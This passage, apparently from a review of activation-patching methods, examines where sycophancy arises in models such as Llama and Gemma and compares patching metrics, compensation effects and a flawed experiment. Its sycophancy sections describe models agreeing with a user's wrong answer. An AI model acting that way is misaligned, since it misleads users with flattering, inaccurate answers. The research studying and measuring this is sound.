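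The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the heads differ. Chen and colleagues copied activations from the point just before the model's first answer to the point just before its second. Only the later prompt contains the model's first reply, so a head might encode the correct answer simply because it reads that reply. A better comparison would use a second turn that thanks the model and asks it to repeat its answer, because both prompts would then include the first reply.

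*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the user's doubt plays a role. In Gemma-3, the 32 heads whose activations best predicted sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement, while the 32 that predicted it worst spread their attention more evenly.

### A signal that works only in its own prompt

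An opinion head could write either the wrong answer ("Sydney") or a reference to it ("the city the user named") to the final token. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying head outputs between unrelated TriviaQA questions, each with its own wrong opinion. They measured whether the source question's wrong answer became more likely in the destination run. Patching answer retrieval heads raised its probability substantially. Patching opinion heads had only about one-fifth of the effect, so Chen and colleagues concluded that opinion heads mainly carry a reference.

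Suppose the destination prompt asks for the capital of Brazil and the user suggests Rio de Janeiro. If a head wrote "the city that the user named" in the Canberra prompt, patching in its output would direct the model to Rio, which it was already likely to answer. "Sydney" would become no more likely, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head carries no information about the user's opinion, although it may be essential to the failure.

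This makes a mismatched source harder to use as a control. If Chen and colleagues are right, almost any state without an opinion might repair the Canberra prompt between layers 12 and 16, because the repair works by removing something. We can use the control to learn how the patch works, but a patch that fails it isn't necessarily in the wrong place.

The one-fifth figure alone doesn't show whether opinion heads carry the answer, because a patched opinion head might have a small effect even if it carried the answer. In the transfer test, the destination prompt still contains its own opinion, and the other opinion heads still respond to it. Answer retrieval heads act later, so they are subject to less interference. The difference isn't simply due to opinion heads being weaker. In a related multiple-choice experiment, the ten strongest heads of each group had nearly the same average recovery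 (about 0.12) in their own comparison.

A more direct test would look for an effect that only a reference could produce. Suppose one prompt reads "Ann says Sydney and Ben says Perth. I agree with Ann." In a second prompt, about Brazil, Ann suggests Rio, Ben suggests São Paulo, and the user agrees with Ben. If copying a head's activation from the first prompt into the second moved the answer from São Paulo to Rio, the head would be carrying something like "the first city mentioned" or "Ann's answer", because a representation of Sydney could not cause that change.

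### A last-layer patch that cannot locate anything

The difference between layers 12 and 17 comes from asking two different questions, but another published location for sycophancy in the same Llama model comes from an error. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions with a wrong user opinion, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Using the logit lens, they found that Llama's preference shifted towards the user's answer at around layer 19.

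They patched elsewhere, however, choosing for each model the single layer where the logit-lens predictions with and without the opinion differed most. This was layer 32, the last, in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the plain state into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying the opinion state into the plain run raised it to 47%. Wang and colleagues conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

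Patching the final token this late works in either direction whatever the cause, so the result doesn't show whether the opinion takes effect at layer 12, layer 19 or some other layer. The only remaining evidence is from the logit lens, which shows when the preference for a letter becomes readable but not when the opinion begins to influence it.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) patched every layer of the same Llama model in turn. They gave the model 400 humanities questions, each with arguments for one wrong answer, and attributed the arguments to three other models. Without the arguments, the probability of the correct answer was 0.764 higher on average. The table shows how much of this gap they closed by copying the final-token state from the run without the arguments into the run with them.

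| Layer of the patch | Gain in probability | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 | About 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and above | About 0.74 | 97% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo place the loss in layers 14 to 18. They contrast this with the late-layer shift in *When Truth Is Overridden*, and say that pressure from several models takes effect earlier than a single user's opinion. But the patching experiments don't support that contrast. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's own sweep, every patch from layer 18 upwards restores about 97%, so a researcher who had patched only the last layer would have called this a late-layer effect too. In Chen and colleagues' sweep with a single user's opinion, the effect of patching starts to rise at around layer 12, which is slightly earlier if anything.

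The difference between layers 12 and 14 may not mean much, because the two studies used different questions, pressure and scores. The same layer can also have a different number in each paper, because Chen and colleagues number Llama's 32 layers from 0 to 31, while Wang and colleagues' numbering goes up to 32.

### A wrong opinion compared with a right one

Another comparison includes a user opinion in both prompts and changes whether it is right or wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used such pairs of TriviaQA prompts and ranked heads by how much their average output differed between the two conditions. Pandey also ranked heads using true and false statements with no user opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings.

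Setting the outputs of the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, the opposite of the effect of zeroing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads. Accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the shared heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which normally helps the model resist the user's opinion.

Both groups could reasonably be called "the heads behind sycophancy", but disabling one makes the model agree less and disabling the other makes it agree more. The comparisons find different heads because their prompts differ in different ways. A head that detects errors responds differently to "Sydney" and "Canberra", so Pandey's comparison finds it. A head that registers the user's view is active in both of Pandey's prompts, so much of its activity cancels out. It is active in only one of Chen and colleagues' prompts,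 so their comparison finds it.

This explanation is plausible but not yet tested directly, because the two papers rank heads by different methods and the results above come from different models. Patching in both comparisons, using the same questions and model, would show whether the two groups of heads are separate.

### From letters to free answers

All of these comparisons also depend on the form of the answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) studied four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions: a user's suggestion, a false record that the model had already chosen the wrong option, an irrelevant fact about that option, and an earlier example of the same question with the wrong label. They patched heads one at a time from the prompt without the cue and ranked them by how many wrong answers each one reversed. They then patched the top eight together on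 cases not used in the ranking.

The eight heads reversed 92% of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama, 20% of the test cases had also been used to choose the heads, so 92% may be slightly too high. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight reversed 44% and the top sixteen 58%.

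The cues do seem to share heads. Gupta and colleagues left one kind of cue out of the ranking, then tested the chosen heads on it, reversing 81% to 98% of the wrong answers in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. This is good evidence that the eight heads are not just a mixture of separate mechanisms, with one or two heads for each cue.

The same approach largely failed on open questions. Gupta and colleagues gave two models TriviaQA questions with a mistaken user belief and patched the heads they had found using multiple-choice questions. They also tried an intermediate format, in which the cue stated the text of the wrong option and the model had to answer with an option's text.

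| Share of wrong answers reversed | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is a letter | 80% | 92% |
| Answer is the text of an option | 20% | 15% |
| Open question | 15.6% | 7.1% (4 of 56) |
| Open question, random heads | 1.3% to 7.1% | 0% to 5.4% |

The figures in the top row don't measure quite the same thing. The Gemma figure covers only user suggestions and comes from seven heads, while the Llama figure covers all four cues. But the gap between the top and second rows is far too large for this difference to explain. Most of the effect disappears when letters no longer serve as the cue and the answer, even though the model still chooses from a set of options.

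In Llama, the patch reversed four of 56 cases, only one more than the best random set. Patching just the three heads that Gupta and colleagues call writers reversed 10, so adding the other heads made the patch worse. The numbers are small, but it would be worth checking whether the other heads do something different when there is no letter to attend to.

This does not necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that eight of the top ten opinion heads in the same Llama model were the same for multiple choice and TriviaQA, because the two results measure different things. A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the effects. If every head had one-tenth of its multiple-choice effect on open questions, the correlation would be 1, but patching the heads might reverse hardly any answers to open questions.

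The two groups of heads also differ. Chen and colleagues compared only heads in layers 0 to 16, but three of the six heads that Gupta and colleagues name in Llama are in layers 17 to 20, where Chen and colleagues place answer retrieval. One of these three is head 24 of layer 17. The strongest head in Sun and colleagues' persuasion experiment on an earlier Llama model has the same position, and it copies the option it attends to. Such a head has nothing to copy when the prompt contains no options.

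The early heads may register the opinion in any format, while other heads retrieve the answer when it isn't a letter. This would fit both papers' results. Patching Chen and colleagues' opinion heads on open questions, and counting how many answers change back, would test whether the early heads work across formats. Ranking all heads again on open questions would test whether other heads retrieve the answer there.

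Gupta and colleagues' results from Gemma-2-2b suggest that such a search could find something. In open questions, they masked the six tokens that one writer head attended to most, which restored 88.0% of the correct answers. Masking the exact words of the user's suggestion restored 87.0%. So the head still attends to the misleading words when there are no answer letters, and the answer still depends on those words. But patching the multiple-choice heads reversed only 15.6% of the errors, so much of the information probably takes another route.

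Gupta and colleagues limit their main claim to multiple choice. It is fair to say that eight heads account for most of the failures in that format in three of the models, but extending this to sycophancy in general would be a false localization. The opposite mistake is just as easy with an open question like the Canberra one. A researcher who patched the same eight heads and saw almost no recovery might conclude that the loss is diffuse, when a different small set of heads could be responsible.

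## Measuring the same patch by probability and by logit difference

In studies of user opinions, Kumarappan and Mujoo measured the probability of the correct answer after patching, while Gupta and colleagues counted how many wrong answers their patches reversed. The choice of score can change which layers and heads look important, even if the patches are identical.

### Five common scores

After a patch, the model outputs a logit z for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers usually turn these logits into one of five scores, shown here for the Canberra case.

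| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Probability | P(Canberra) = exp(z of Canberra) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens |
| Log probability | ln P(Canberra) |
| Logit difference | z of Canberra - z of Sydney |
| Accuracy | 1 if Canberra has the highest logit, otherwise 0 |
| KL divergence | sum over all tokens of P(success run) × ln(P(success run) / P(patched run)) |

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the patched run's whole output is from the success run's. It is 0 when the two match, so a good patch lowers it. The logit difference is the only one of the five measures that uses just two tokens' logits. It equals the difference between those tokens' log probabilities, because both log probabilities contain the same sum over all tokens, which cancels.

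### Four equal components

Suppose that Canberra and Sydney are the only possible answers. The probability of Canberra then depends on the logit difference alone:

P(Canberra) = 1 / (1 + exp(-logit difference))

Suppose the logit difference is -6 on the failure prompt and +6 on the success prompt, and four components account for the whole gap, each adding 3 when patched. The table shows the effect of patching them one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place.

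| Components patched | Logit difference | P(Canberra) | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability | Recovery in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -6 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | -3 | 4.7% | 25% | 4.5% | 49% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | +3 | 95.3% | 75% | 95.5% | 99% |
| 4 | +6 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patching any one component alone gives the result in the second row. Each patch closes a quarter of the gap in logit difference, which accurately reflects the component's contribution. In probability, each closes only about 4.5%, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the effect is diffuse and none of these components matters.

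Patching cumulatively produces the opposite error. The second and third patches account for about 91% of the gain in probability, so two of the four components seem responsible for nearly all of the effect. Shuffling the order would expose this false localization, but reversing it wouldn't, because the same two components would still be in the middle.

Log probability has a different distortion. It flattens once the correct answer is far ahead, so noising, which copies a component from the failure run into the success run, makes every component look unimportant. For example, patching one component from the success run into the failure run closes 49% of the gap, but noising the same component opens only 1% of it.

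Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so the components' contributions to it approximately add up. Probabilities don't add this way, since raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Even for logit differences, the additivity is only approximate, because the final normalization rescales the stream and a patch may change the outputs of later components.

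Their example uses GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As later layers are patched, the rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15. A modest rise in logit difference at around layer 17 produces a steep rise in probability, after which the log probability levels off. Someone looking for the decisive layer could choose 15 or 17 from the same patches, depending on the metric.

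### Counting corrected answers

Accuracy is even more sensitive to thresholds. In the four-component example, no single patch corrects the answer. When the patches are applied cumulatively, the third is credited with the entire improvement because it breaks the tie.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used a yes-or-no score on failures caused by wording. They collected school mathematics problems that a model originally solved but failed after the names or number format changed, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They replaced the hidden states at the tokens that differed with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. This recovered the correct answer in 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. Based on these results, they call the failures localized in Llama, distributed in Mistral and entangled in Qwen.

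The difference between 43 and 0 is far too large to be chance, but the counts don't show how close the unsuccessful patches came to succeeding. If Qwen's wrong answers led by a wide margin, a patch at one layer could remove most of that margin and still count as a failure. Or the patches may have done nothing. The average logit difference for the same patches would distinguish these two cases, and only the second would support the claim that Qwen's failures have no single location.

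### Heads that lower the correct answer

Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against the correct answer. In the names task, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, when they scored patches by logit difference. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

They missed head 11.10 when they measured by probability. They had made the failing run by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". In that run, the model gave the original correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to score -0.027 or lower to be detected, which meant pushing the probability almost to zero, and head 11.10 scored -0.022. When they corrupted the second "John" with noise instead, the probability started at 0.13 and they detected both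 heads.

The problem got worse when Zhang and Nanda used a stronger corruption, replacing all three names with unrelated ones, so that "John and Mary ... John" became something like "Alice and Bob ... Carol". The model then gave the original answer a probability of 0.0005, and both negative heads disappeared from the probability map, although they were still visible with logit difference.

When they replaced only the first two names, logit difference identified the three name movers and both negative heads, but probability identified only one name mover, 9.9, and neither negative head. KL divergence identified the three name movers but also missed the negative heads. It has no floor of this kind, so it must have missed them for another reason.

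The two scores also give different results for heads that help. Zhang and Nanda tested a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function by copying the name of the right argument. They detected only heads 3.0 and 3.6 when scoring by probability, and earlier work had found that these heads move the name to the output. They detected both of these and five more when scoring by logit difference. The extra heads may not all be important, but probability alone would have suggested a mechanism with a single step. On the task about years, they missed one of the four known heads when scoring by probability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that no single combination of patching method and score recovers the full set of known heads on the names task.

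When a prompt loses the correct answer, it helps to check that answer's starting probability before reading the map. If the failure prompt gives Canberra a probability of 0.0005, that probability can barely fall, so the map can't show which components of the success run lower it. Patching in the other direction leaves the probability more room to move. In the names task, the correct name has an average probability of 0.48 on the original prompt, so it can rise if a patch removes the effect of a head that was lowering it.

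### A sharper map of factual recall

Zhang and Nanda also compared the two scores in their factual recall experiment, again restoring five MLP layers at a time but now at every token of the subject's name. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| How they made the failing run | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
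|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the two prompts have different subjects, probability makes the last subject token look more than four times as important as the middle ones, while logit difference makes them look nearly equal. With noise instead, the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. The claim that the model recalls facts at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger when measured by probability. The tendency was the same for other window sizes and in GPT-J.

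The curve that inflates the joint effect of several layers would also produce this pattern. Suppose there are two possible answers and the logit difference starts at -4. A patch that adds 1 raises the probability by 2.9 percentage points, and a patch that adds 2 raises it by 10.1, so the second looks 3.4 times as strong when it changes the logit difference by only twice as much. The probability map correctly shows which patches make the model more likely to output "Paris", but it exaggerates the differences between the components that contribute to that answer.

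Dividing by a small probability can sharpen a map further. For arithmetic problems in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a score from earlier work that includes the relative gain in the correct answer's probability. When they replaced the numbers, this score produced an extremely pronounced peak because the correct answer's probability in the failing run was usually tiny. Rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and from 0.1 to 0.109 both add 0.009, but the first is a relative gain of 900% and the second is a gain of 9%.

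Zhang and Nanda generally advise against probability and recommend logit difference. Logit difference reveals negative components and cancels effects that are irrelevant to the question. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help the model choose between John and Mary, but it can raise the probability of both. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes recovery in logit difference as standard, although researchers disagree about how to interpret it when a patch copies only one direction of an activation.

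### When damage looks like recovery

The main argument against logit difference is that a patch can raise it by breaking the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the failing run probably gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any patch that indiscriminately damages the computation will tend to make that answer less likely and so raise the logit difference.

In the following invented example, the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens besides Canberra and Sydney, all with a logit of 0.

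| Run | Logit of Canberra | Logit of Sydney | Recovery in logit difference | P(Canberra) | Canberra and Sydney together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prompt | 14 | 20 | 0% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| Patch that repairs | 17 | 17 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Patch that damages | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Success prompt | 20 | 14 | 100% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The two patches have the same recovery in logit difference, but after the second one the model would almost never name either city. The damage is visible in other scores, where recovery is close to 0% in probability and about 3% in log probability or KL divergence.

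How high a damaging patch can score depends on the pair of prompts. If it leaves the two answers with equal logits, then:

recovery = -failure / (success - failure)

If the logit difference is -1 on the failure prompt and +3 on the success prompt, as in the first Canberra example, a patch must close 25% of the gap to bring the logit difference to zero. With -9 and +1, it must close 90%. The risk is therefore greatest when the model is confidently wrong on the failure prompt and only just right on the success prompt. Such pairs are likely to be common in studies of wording, where researchers often select failures by the model's answers and not by its confidence.

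Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary first is best, as Garg and Beck do. In the table, where that average is almost zero, the repair raises Canberra's logit from 14 to 17 and the damage lowers it to 5.

A fall in the wrong answer's logit doesn't prove damage, though, because a perfect repair could also cause it. The user's opinion may raise only the logit for "Sydney", so undoing its effect would lower that logit and leave the one for "Canberra" unchanged. Similarly, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the average change over all four options, because some components may support the correct option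 only by lowering the others. If a repair lowered Sydney from 20 to 8 and left Canberra at 14, the two cities would still have 96% of the probability between them. Unlike the fall in Sydney's logit, their combined probability distinguishes this repair from the damaging patch.

### Requiring probability on the two answers

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They copied the final-token state from one prompt into another, layer by layer, and recorded whether the answer flipped. They counted a flip as a success only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 0.30 of the total probability.

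Without this requirement, a patch that left 0.1% on "cat" and 0.05% on "dog" would count as a flip to "cat", although the model would almost certainly output something else. As a control, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched in random vectors of the same length as the real state. With the requirement, these patches counted as flips in only about 2% of cases. At the best layers, patching in real states from a prompt with the opposite answer flipped the answer in nearly all cases, so broken outputs can't explain the main result.

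The requirement applies only to flips. Thavarasa and Sukumar also report a graded recovery in logit difference, which doesn't have this requirement, so the damaging patch in the table above would still score 50% on that measure.

A threshold of 0.30 also has to suit the prompt. After eight examples that all end in "dog" or "cat", a working model should put most of its probability on those two words. For the Canberra question, it might begin its answer with "The" even on the success prompt, which would leave the two cities' combined probability below 0.30 before any patching. A researcher could instead compare the combined probability in the patched run with that in the success run. If it is 0.25 in the success run and 0.24 in the patched run, there is no sign of damage.

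### Comparing whole outputs

KL divergence detects damage without requiring the researcher to set a threshold or choose a wrong answer for comparison. But it counts every difference from the success run, including those unrelated to the question, which is a particular drawback when the prompts are worded differently. If the rewording makes the model more likely to begin with "The", a patch can lower KL divergence by reversing that effect without changing the choice of city.

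There are numerical problems too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values in Pythia-160M, because the computer rounded some very small probabilities to exactly zero. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked a standard tool that disables the edges of a circuit one at a time and scores each by KL divergence. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%.

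| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit numbers | Correct top 1,000 edges, 32-bit | Correct top 1,000 edges, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Years, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| Names, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 38% |

The 32-bit errors affect scores below about one millionth, so they wouldn't change which edges look most important. But they could change which weak edges pass a low threshold, and therefore how many components a mechanism seems to have. With 16-bit numbers, which researchers often use to fit large models into memory, even the top of the ranking can be unreliable. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all of these errors by computing the divergence directly from the logits.

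Different scores sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with the similarity between internal vectors, in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on a task about capitals, and reported nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording several scores for every patch, since computing them takes little time compared with running the model. They regard agreement as stronger evidence than any one score, and trust logit difference most where the scores conflict.

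### Different wrong answers and answer formats

A logit difference compares the correct answer with one chosen wrong answer, and the obvious choice may no longer be the most likely wrong answer after a patch. Suppose a patch changes the logits to 15 for Canberra, 10 for Sydney and 19 for Melbourne. The logit difference between Canberra and Sydney rises from -6 to +5, a recovery of 92%, but the model now answers Melbourne. The check on combined probability would catch this, because Canberra and Sydney would together have less than 2% of the probability.

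This can easily happen when two wordings lead to different mistakes. The researcher could score Canberra against each likely rival separately, or against several at once. In a study of how models rate their own confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternative ratings from the logit of the original one. An average treats all rivals equally, however, so if Melbourne were one of nine wrong cities, its rise would count for only a ninth. Log odds avoid this:

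log odds of Canberra = ln(P(Canberra) / (1 - P(Canberra)))

This measure equals the logit difference when there are only two possible answers, and when there are more, the most probable competing answers affect it most. On this scale, recovery is 17% for the patch that led to Melbourne and about 1% for the damaging patch in the earlier table.

The logit difference doesn't help if the prompts lead to different answer formats. Suppose a reworded failure prompt makes the model write a full sentence that ends by naming Sydney. At the first token, the model gives 95% to "The", 3% to "Canberra" and 1% to "Sydney". The logit difference between Canberra and Sydney is already positive (+1.1), so it doesn't show the failure. A patch that only stopped the model from starting with "The" would multiply the other probabilities by 20, raising Canberra from 3% to 60%. The logit difference would correctly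 show no change in the preference between the cities, but neither score would measure the answer the model gives.

The simplest solution is to end both prompts with the same first words of an answer, such as "The capital is", so that the next token should be a city in both. Campbell and colleagues did this to study lying, and Chen and colleagues did it to study sycophancy. Adding these words changes the prompts slightly, so the researcher has to check that the original failure still occurs.

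Even with a fixed format, the chosen tokens may not measure the intended answer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) describes a task where the logits of "Yes" and "No" did not match the distribution they were supposed to represent. Patching the last layer still reproduced the source run's output, so passing that check doesn't rule out this problem.

### Answers that span several tokens

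Scoring only the first token can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the years 1741 and 1748 differ only in their second token. Their logit difference at the first token is zero in every run, so the map would show no effect wherever the researcher patched.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, avoided this problem when they studied how models that accept images read numbers from bar charts. They scored each complete answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

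score of answer = sum of ln P(token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens)

To compute this score, the researcher feeds in each possible answer and reads off the probability of each token in turn. The correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's replaces the logit difference, and the recovery formula stays the same. Niu and colleagues used the score only on pairs of inputs that both models answered correctly, so they haven't tested it on failures.

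Longer answers tend to get lower scores because every extra token adds another negative log probability. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, as *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) does to measure confidence, but it can reverse the model's preference. Suppose a model gives the single token "Mumbai" a probability of 30%, "New" a probability of 10%, and "Delhi" a probability of 99% after "New". The model is three times as likely to answer Mumbai, yet the average log probability is higher for New Delhi (-1.16 compared with -1.20). Recovery doesn't usually need the correction, because a length penalty that is the same in all three runs cancels out.

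*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes scores for individual tokens from scores for the whole sequence. Token scores can show which part of an answer a patch affects, but each is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier tokens correctly. A patch might make "Delhi" almost certain after "New" without making the model any more likely to write "New".

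If the answers' first tokens differ, scoring only those tokens may be good enough. *Reason to Rote* (2025) defends this partly with evidence that models predict the first token of a name about as accurately as the full name. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested longer answers by replacing "dog" and "cat" with pairs such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog", and scoring the whole sequence. With single-token answers in Gemma-3-4B, patches up to layer 22 had carried whether the rule's condition was true, and patches from layer 23 onward had carried the answer word. The boundary was the same for the longer answers, all of which had distinct first tokens.

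## When no single layer or head restores the answer

Even with well-matched tokens and a suitable score, patching each layer and head individually may not restore the correct answer. The mechanism may be spread over many components. But the same result can occur if only a few components are involved and they depend on one another or stand in for one another, or if the patch itself is faulty.

### AND and OR circuits

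Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C connects to the output. They call it an AND circuit if C needs both inputs and an OR circuit if either is enough. Each direction of patching fully reveals only one of these two circuit types.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER circuit, in which each input contributes part of the result, and proves that patching in either direction finds the whole circuit. The last row of the table shows another case, with a third input D, where patching fails in both directions.

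| What the correct answer needs | Found by patching success into failure | Found by patching failure into success |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (AND) | C | A, B, C |
| A or B (OR) | A, B, C | C |
| A plus B (ADDER) | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Any two of A, B and D | C | C |

In the last row, restoring one input leaves two still failing, and breaking one leaves two still working. A researcher who patches one input at a time could therefore miss all three, even after testing both directions.

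In the earlier Canberra example, either of two heads could write "Sydney" alone, so they form an OR circuit for the error. They form an AND circuit for the correct answer, because both heads must be restored. The residual stream at the final token, where the heads' outputs are added together, can also play the role of C. In that case, a map of individual heads has no bright spot.

### Components that compensate

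Disabling one component can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers overwrote one layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts, a form of noising. They then compared the direct effect, the loss of that layer's own contribution to the top answer's logit, with the total effect, which includes the resulting changes in all later layers.

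One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since disabling a layer can also disrupt later ones. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss:

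visible effect = direct effect - compensation = X - 0.7X = 0.3X

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when later layers compensate for 70% of a disabled head's effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible, but compensation can change how heads rank. Suppose a middle-layer head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and a last-layer head adds 1. With 70% compensation, disabling the middle-layer head lowers the logit by only 0.9. Disabling the last-layer head lowers it by the full 1 because no later attention layer can compensate. The last-layer head therefore looks more important, even though it contributes less.

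The 70% is an average for whole layers in one model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads, including those of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Downstream components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers.

A researcher can look for the compensating components directly. On the names task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after disabling the three name movers. A head's share of the repair is the increase in its contribution divided by the total increase over all later components.

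### Backups that are active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that many "backup" components are active from the start, not only after another component fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on its answer.

Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured the contribution of later components, and found that it approximately followed a straight line:

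contribution = constant + slope × signal

Of 81 later components, 68 had contributions whose slope against signal strength was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights, because a typical one opposes the verdict in the undisturbed model and does so less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others well, with a median error of 9% of the response range. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

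The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose preferred words relate to truth or falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. But if the linear relationship holds more widely, patching in both directions won't reveal the compensation. A backup that activates only after a component fails hides that component from noising. A counterweight weakens the effect of denoising as well as noising, because restoring the signal also restores the opposition to it.

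Patching components together can reveal more than patching each one alone. In the models with two main neurons, disturbing both affected the later components more than disturbing either alone, and for small disturbances, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### A flat map with an impossible value

Compensation is unlikely to explain the flat result that Marín reported for LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The experiment used 300 questions about transport, medicine and finance, each followed by either a correct or an incorrect token. For example, "In the US, an ambulance responds to a medical emergency. Dial:" was followed by "911" in the correct run and by "999", the British number, in the incorrect run. Marín copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time, and measured how much the correct token's logit recovered.

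| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B (40 layers) | About 0 | -0.01 | -0.05 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B (24 layers), excluded | About 1 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

Recovery varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 0.80 to 0.98. An average of zero with a standard deviation near 1 could mean that half the patches fully restored the logit and half moved it equally far the wrong way. In Mistral, recovery averaged 0.32 on questions that required specialist knowledge and -0.06 on neutral ones. Marín considered this difference too small and inconsistent to support a particular location.

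Marín excluded StableLM because recovery was near or above 1 everywhere, even at the first layer, and traced this to a bug. StableLM stores its layers under a different name in the code, so the patching program matched the saved states to the wrong layers. According to Marín, the program was inserting nearly finished states at every depth. The corrected program saves and inserts states through the same mechanism, but Marín has not yet rerun StableLM with it.

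The exclusion was right, but part of Marín's reasoning for it was wrong. Marín argues that a first-layer patch can't restore the answer because it can't supply the later computation, but the model carries out that computation after the patch. The two runs have identical text up to the last token, and earlier tokens can't attend to it, so the runs differ only at that token. Copying its residual stream from the correct run before the first layer therefore has the same effect as replacing "999" with "911", and the rest of the patched run is identical to the correct run. Copying it at any later layer also makes the rest of the run identical.

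A working patch would therefore give exactly 1 at every layer and for every question, apart from rounding. StableLM's values vary too much to pass this test, and those of LLaMA-2 and Mistral are even further from 1. Unless the runs differed in some way that Marín doesn't describe, the patches probably didn't copy the intended states in these two models either. If so, the flat result isn't evidence of a distributed mechanism, or of a localized one that single-layer patching missed.

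Even if this experiment were done correctly, every value in its map would be 1, so it couldn't locate anything. Patching individual heads or MLP layers would be more informative.

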